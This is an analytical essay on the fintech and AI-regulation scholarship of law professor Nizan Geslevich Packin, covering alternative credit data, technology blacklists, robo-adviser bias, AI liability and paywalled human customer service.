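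They also want the bureau to oversee "finfluencers", people who promote investments on social media. Promoters would have to tell regulators in advance about their fees, conflicts of interest and wallet addresses, and those who broke the rules would pay their proceeds into a fund for customers. In 2016 the same authors had rejected disclosure as a remedy for social credit because consumers rarely understand what they read. Disclosing to a regulator instead partly avoids that problem.

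### Does more data mean more credit?

The case for alternative data starts with people who are poorly served by conventional credit scores. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Hiller and Jones (2022) describe how hard it is to escape a low score, but they are cautious about whether products that use social media activity, college grades or the time of day someone applies really widen access to credit.

Some of the evidence is encouraging. In 2019 the CFPB reported Upstart's own test results, in which its model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional one, and approved applicants were charged 16% less on average. In July 2025 the US housing finance regulator said it would let mortgage lenders use VantageScore 4.0 for loans they sell to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. That score can include rent and utility payments, and its developer says it can rate about 33 million more people than older models,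 though many of them may get a low score.

These examples only partly answer Packin and Lev-Aretz, because rent and bank records show how a person handles her own money and don't depend on her friends. If such records can help her get credit, lenders have less reason to examine her social life, and borrowers give up less by exercising the right to be unnetworked than it seemed in 2016.

*Design of a Modular Architecture Based on AI and Blockchain* proposes a similar choice in a blockchain system of small loans for people without a credit history. A model estimates the risk of default from financial data that the applicant has agreed to share, and the blockchain records the terms of the loan but no personal data. Applicants wouldn't need to build a record by trading crypto. The system is still a design, so there is no evidence from its use that more people would get loans or that the model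 would treat them fairly.

### Hadar Jabotinsky and the technologies governments block

Packin has also written about blacklists and bans with Hadar Jabotinsky, who founded a research centre that studies financial markets, crises and technology. Packin and Jabotinsky (2024), in *Blacklisting or Banning Technologies That Scare Us*, begin with Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT and the decision by New York City's education department to block it. They treat blacklisting and banning as different tools, although officials often use the words interchangeably. They also separate two reasons for blacklisting a company or product. One is that it takes part in illegal activity or fails to comply with binding rules. The other is a moral or ethical objection, and they give the first Trump administration's view of TikTok as an example.

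A company that has broken a rule can change its conduct and ask to come off the list. Italy, for example, lifted its ban in April 2023, about a month after imposing it, once OpenAI had added privacy information and controls. A company that officials simply distrust has no such set of changes to make. The authors recommend ways to make blacklisting more effective, but they are uneasy about "regulation by enforcement", in which an agency punishes conduct before it has written a clear rule. According to Baruch's summary of the article, Zicklin School of Business' *High-Wire Act* (2025), agencies fall behind because they have limited resources and less technical expertise, and because private companies move fast.

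Blacklists can be difficult to enforce in crypto. In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that hides where crypto came from. The core contracts kept running because nobody could switch them off. A federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, because software that no one can own or change isn't property under the sanctions law. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list in March 2025.

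### Other partnerships

Several of Packin's other joint projects are about how companies govern themselves. She and Benjamin Edwards wrote *Regulating Culture* (2016), on improving corporate governance through provisions against arbitration, in which a private decision-maker settles disputes instead of a court. *Distributed Governance* (2017), written with Edwards and Carla Reyes, discusses organisations whose members make decisions by voting on a blockchain. *Board Observers* (2024), written with Anat Alon-Beck, is about people who attend board meetings but cannot vote. They may hear everything the directors hear without owing the company a director's legal duties.

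She and Srinivas Nippani wrote *Ranking Season* (2022), about commercial banks that discriminate against consumers. They have also urged regulators to police "conduct risk", the danger that a bank's behaviour will harm its customers or the market. She wrote with John Bagby about using technology to shorten the delay between a new activity and the rules for it, and with Sean Stein Smith about crypto, environmental goals and tax.

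*The Matrix of Privacy* (2023), written with Leon Anidjar and Argyri Panezi, deals with privacy and data infrastructure in the metaverse, the shared virtual worlds that technology companies were then promoting. Baruch College also lists a 2023 article in *Science* on using research to shape policies that protect children online, a subject close to her solo work on children who trade shares. She was the lead editor of a Cambridge handbook on the law of non-fungible tokens, the blockchain records that people use to trade digital art and other items. Tel Aviv University's *Publications* dates the handbook to November 2024.

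Her latest dated joint article is *Hooked and Hustled*, the 2025 study of trading apps.

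## What has she argued in Forbes and other newspapers?

Packin wrote for newspapers before she had a column. The University of Haifa lists a piece for the Israeli business daily Calcalist in March 2016 and another for American Banker that June. She wrote both with Lev-Aretz, on technology companies in finance and on the use of Facebook data in lending. Her earliest listed piece for Forbes is *Breaking Up Is Hard To Do, But That May Be Where Big Tech Is Heading*, dated 16 November 2018.

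The University of Milan calls her "a contributor to Forbes", which means an outside columnist rather than a staff reporter. Forbes opened its website to large numbers of contributors from about 2010. Most have other jobs, choose their own subjects and post their articles without an editor reading them first. Forbes labels these articles as the writers' own opinions.

The Haifa and Baruch lists together include 24 Forbes columns, some written with co-authors. Six are from 2020, her busiest year, and the latest three are from 2024. It is unclear whether she still writes the column, because Haifa's list of opinion pieces ends in August 2023 and Baruch's list of publications ends in 2024.

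### Which came first, the column or the article?

Baruch College says that she regularly publishes parts of her studies in the column, and the titles and dates support this. *Is RegTech The Answer To Corporate Governance And Risk Management Issues?* (February 2019) followed her 2018 article on compliance technology. But *Show Me The (Data About The) Money!* appeared in Forbes in January 2020, about a year before the law review article of the same name, while she was still presenting drafts of the article at conferences.

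The gap between column and article was longer when she wrote about children who trade shares. In the title of a June 2021 column, she asked whether such trading was "Sound Investment Education Or An Early Gambling Addiction?" Her article on the subject was published in 2023, and the joint study of trading apps that borrow from gambling in 2025. A law review can take a year or more to publish an article, so a column lets her raise a question while regulators are still considering it.

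Other columns were about recent news. *Bankruptcy And Crypto* appeared on 15 July 2022, two days after the crypto lender Celsius filed for bankruptcy. On 17 November, six days after the exchange FTX filed, she asked in the title of another column where FTX's "Break The Glass" plan was. Her 2013 article on living wills was also about emergency plans for failing firms.

### Warnings about automated investment advice

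Her second Forbes column, published on 18 December 2018, was titled *Why We Still Want Humans, And Not (Just) Robots, To Invest Our Money*. Six months later, she reported in the Wall Street Journal that people seemed to have more confidence in robots than in humans.

In that column, *Why Investors Should Be Wary of Automated Advice* (14 June 2019), she presented the survey of 800 people that she published in full the next year. A draft was already public. LeCompte's *Automation Bias Among Individual Investors* summarised a March 2019 version for people who manage their own money.

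Wealth Professional's *Investors may be more partial to having machines manage their portfolios* describes the column in detail. Packin thought respondents probably preferred the automated adviser because they saw the algorithm as a superior authority. She rejected the explanation that they preferred it because such services are cheap and easy to reach, since the survey had given them no information about cost or access.

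Her reply on cost is only partly convincing. Respondents could have known from advertisements or experience that robo-advisers are cheap, even though the survey didn't mention it. That could explain why more of them would use the service again after a loss, since a loss is easier to forgive when the service is cheap, but it wouldn't easily explain why they were more confident that they had received the best recommendation.

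She then argued that this trust is misplaced because people choose the data an algorithm uses and the method it applies, and can build in their own biases without meaning to. The column also gave an early version of her 2020 article's warnings about second opinions and risk-taking.

In December 2019 Packin gave readers of Bottom Line a shorter version. As an example, she cited a study that found Schwab's robo-adviser typically put 10% or more of a portfolio into gold and cash, whatever the client's circumstances. She advised readers to get sample portfolios from several services before choosing one, because the same goals and risk tolerance could produce very different recommendations. She also described her respondents as "800 investors", although they had only imagined investing.

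### Whom does the algorithm work for?

Packin's main concern was that algorithms make mistakes. *The road less travelled* (2019), a blog post replying to the Journal column, raised an objection more serious than any doubt about the survey. It pointed out that an algorithm can work exactly as its owner intends and still serve the customer badly, because it also serves other people.

The post begins with drivers heading to an airport. If a navigation app sends them all down the same road, they may all miss their flights, so a good app has to send some of them another way. The company behind the app could give the fastest road to whoever pays most. In investing, the best time to buy a share is just before everyone else does, so a firm that advises thousands of clients could favour some of them.

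This is a problem for the column because, according to Wealth Professional, Packin accepted that algorithms don't have the conflicts of interest that sway human advisers. The company that runs a program still has revenue to protect, even if the program itself earns no commission. For example, a robo-adviser might keep $5,000 of a client's $50,000 in cash at its own bank. If the bank lends that money at 4% and pays the client 1%, it makes $150 a year from an account that may carry no advisory fee.

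Her own example turned out to involve this kind of conflict. In June 2022, Schwab agreed to pay $187 million to settle charges by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main US regulator of investment markets, without admitting or denying them. According to the commission, Schwab's own data showed that holding the cash would leave clients with less money under most market conditions. Schwab's bank lent the cash out and kept the difference in interest. In Bottom Line, Packin had attributed the gold and cash to programmers' assumptions.

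Her advice to compare portfolios would still have helped, since a client who looked at three services might have wondered why one held so much cash. Her proposals for regulators would have helped less. They were mostly the disclosures and warnings she set out in full the next year, and none of them would necessarily tell clients which party earns the interest on their cash.

A general warning can also do harm if it discourages people from using automated tools. The *Investor Alert* from FINRA, the private body that oversees American brokers, lists low cost, ease of use and broad access among the tools' possible benefits, alongside its cautions. Someone with $2,000 to invest may have no human adviser. Still, the public seems open to stronger rules. In the Consumer Reports survey of June 2026, 57% of Americans said that existing laws don't adequately protect them from the risks of AI in financial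 services.

### Should an AI product take the blame?

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, or able to have feelings and experiences. Google rejected the claim and dismissed him the next month. That summer, as people argued about the status of AI, Packin wrote an article for Calcalist with Ori Freiman, then a researcher at the University of Toronto. The Toronto Star published it in English in early August.

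Freiman and Geslevich Packin (2022) argue in *AI Products Cannot be Moral Agents* that the technology industry must answer for what it develops. A moral agent is someone who can act rightly or wrongly and whom others can fairly blame. In the passage quoted by the University of Haifa's *In the News*, they give a practical reason for not treating AI products as moral agents. They argue that debates about whether an algorithm is sentient or has rights distract people from deciding who should be liable when it does harm. These debates also give companies an excuse, since a company could say that the AI, not the company, was responsible for a bad result.

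Air Canada soon tried something similar. Its chatbot had wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. When he sought the money, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia described this as a suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, rejected it and ordered the airline to pay him about C$800.

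The case supports their warning about excuses, but it also shows a difficulty with the remedy. The tribunal held the airline responsible because the chatbot was part of its website, and it didn't need to decide whether the software's developer was also at fault. Often one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third puts it in front of customers. Holding "the industry" responsible doesn't settle how these companies should divide liability. With the blockchain lending programs that Packin studied with Lev-Aretz, it may be hard to find any company to hold liable.

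The argument also has a gap. It may be dangerous to let companies treat their products as moral agents, but that doesn't prove no product could ever be one. The philosopher Christian List thinks the question is open. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, he compares AI systems with corporations and other organised groups, which also pursue goals without being human, and asks whether such entities could bear responsibility themselves.

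The comparison with corporations weakens the claim that responsibility must fall either on the AI or on people. Courts can hold a company liable for fraud and also punish the manager who committed it, so a law that recognised an AI system as responsible could leave its maker responsible too. But the comparison also shows why Freiman and Packin were worried. A company can pay damages because it has assets, and its shareholders usually lose no more than they invested. An AI system owns nothing unless someone gives it money, so a victim with a claim against the system alone might win and collect nothing. That is a good reason to keep a solvent company liable, whatever philosophers conclude about moral agency.

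### Charging extra for a person

In a Forbes column of 22 May 2023, Packin and Freiman returned to the responsibilities of companies that automate. The title, *Automation's Hidden Costs: The Case Against A Paywalled Human Touch* (Freiman and Geslevich Packin, 2023), compares charging for access to a person with charging to read an online article.

Such charges predate chatbots. In 1995, First National Bank of Chicago began charging some customers $3 to see a teller for business they could have done at a cash machine. AI makes the practice easier to extend, because software can now handle conversations that once needed an employee.

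*Paywalling humans* (2025), a law journal article on the University of Haifa's research portal, opposes making human customer service a premium product. It accepts that phone menus, chatbots and virtual agents are convenient and efficient, but argues that the people who most need human help are often the least able to pay for it. Elderly and disabled customers may be unable to use the automated system, and a poor customer with an unusual problem may have no other way to solve it. The article calls for clear rules on the affordability of human help and discusses how the FTC and the CFPB could enforce consumer protection law here.

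Companies might keep their human staff without any such rule. Knowledge at Wharton's *What jobs will AI replace* describes research by Stefano Puntoni and colleagues, who found that consumers prefer human labour for certain products and services. Companies that automate only to save money may therefore lose something their customers value. The worry about paywalls remains, though, because a company can charge for human contact if customers value it, and those who can't afford it will still get the chatbot.

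Cost is a harder objection. Suppose a bank has 1,000 customers, and 100 of them each make one call a year that costs $10 to answer. The bank can charge each caller $10, or it can charge every customer $1. If the law forbids the first option, customers who never call will pay for those who do. That seems fair when the callers can't use the app, but less so when they are wealthy customers who like talking to someone. A bank could give free human help only to people who need it, but they might then have to prove a disability or explain their difficulties to a machine first.

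This connects to the earlier columns on investment advice. If a robo-adviser's customers have to pay extra to speak to a person, fewer of them will get a human second opinion.

### Musk, OpenAI and the "genies"

Packin wrote about OpenAI in a 2024 Forbes column, *Observing OpenAI's Affair With Musk: A Legal Drama Unfolds*. Elon Musk and Sam Altman were among the founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in 2015. Nicholls (2026) explains in *Elon Musk vs Sam Altman* that Musk's suit resulted from a long feud over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a for-profit enterprise. Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew that case in June and filed a new one in federal court in August. The federal court ruled against him in 2026 after a three-week trial in Oakland, according to KQED.

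ASUH mentioned her comments on the dispute when it interviewed her in March 2024, so she had probably been writing about the first suit. Asked about the challenges and opportunities of AI, she spoke mostly about services that adapt to each user, like a video game designed around one player's preferences. She thought the advantages of these services were that they offer more possibilities at lower cost and can meet a person's needs at any hour.

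Her main worry was bias. The people who build these systems are biased, she said, whether they intend to be or not, and the systems can amplify those biases while making them harder to trace. They are harder to trace for a customer who sees only her own result, but an auditor with access to the program can test for them by submitting the same loan application a thousand times and changing only the applicant's name. That test wouldn't work on a loan officer, who would soon notice the repeated applications. Packin had called for audits of this general kind in her research on second opinions.

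She had also become more doubtful that disclosure helps customers. In the Journal in 2019, she wanted automated advisers to disclose possible biases. In 2024 she told ASUH that companies don't always disclose everything, and that full disclosure overwhelms people. Even consumers who spent a third of their lives reading contracts would have no power to change the terms. A one-line warning is easier to read than a contract, but the customer still has to accept the terms or go without.

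She didn't suggest stopping the technology, and said it isn't possible to put "all these genies back into their bottles", including social media moderation and Bitcoin. She wanted lawmakers, regulators and companies to work together on how technology could improve people's opportunities without exposing them to new harms. She also said that developers and companies pursue technology for profit, which makes them awkward partners in writing rules that might reduce their profits.
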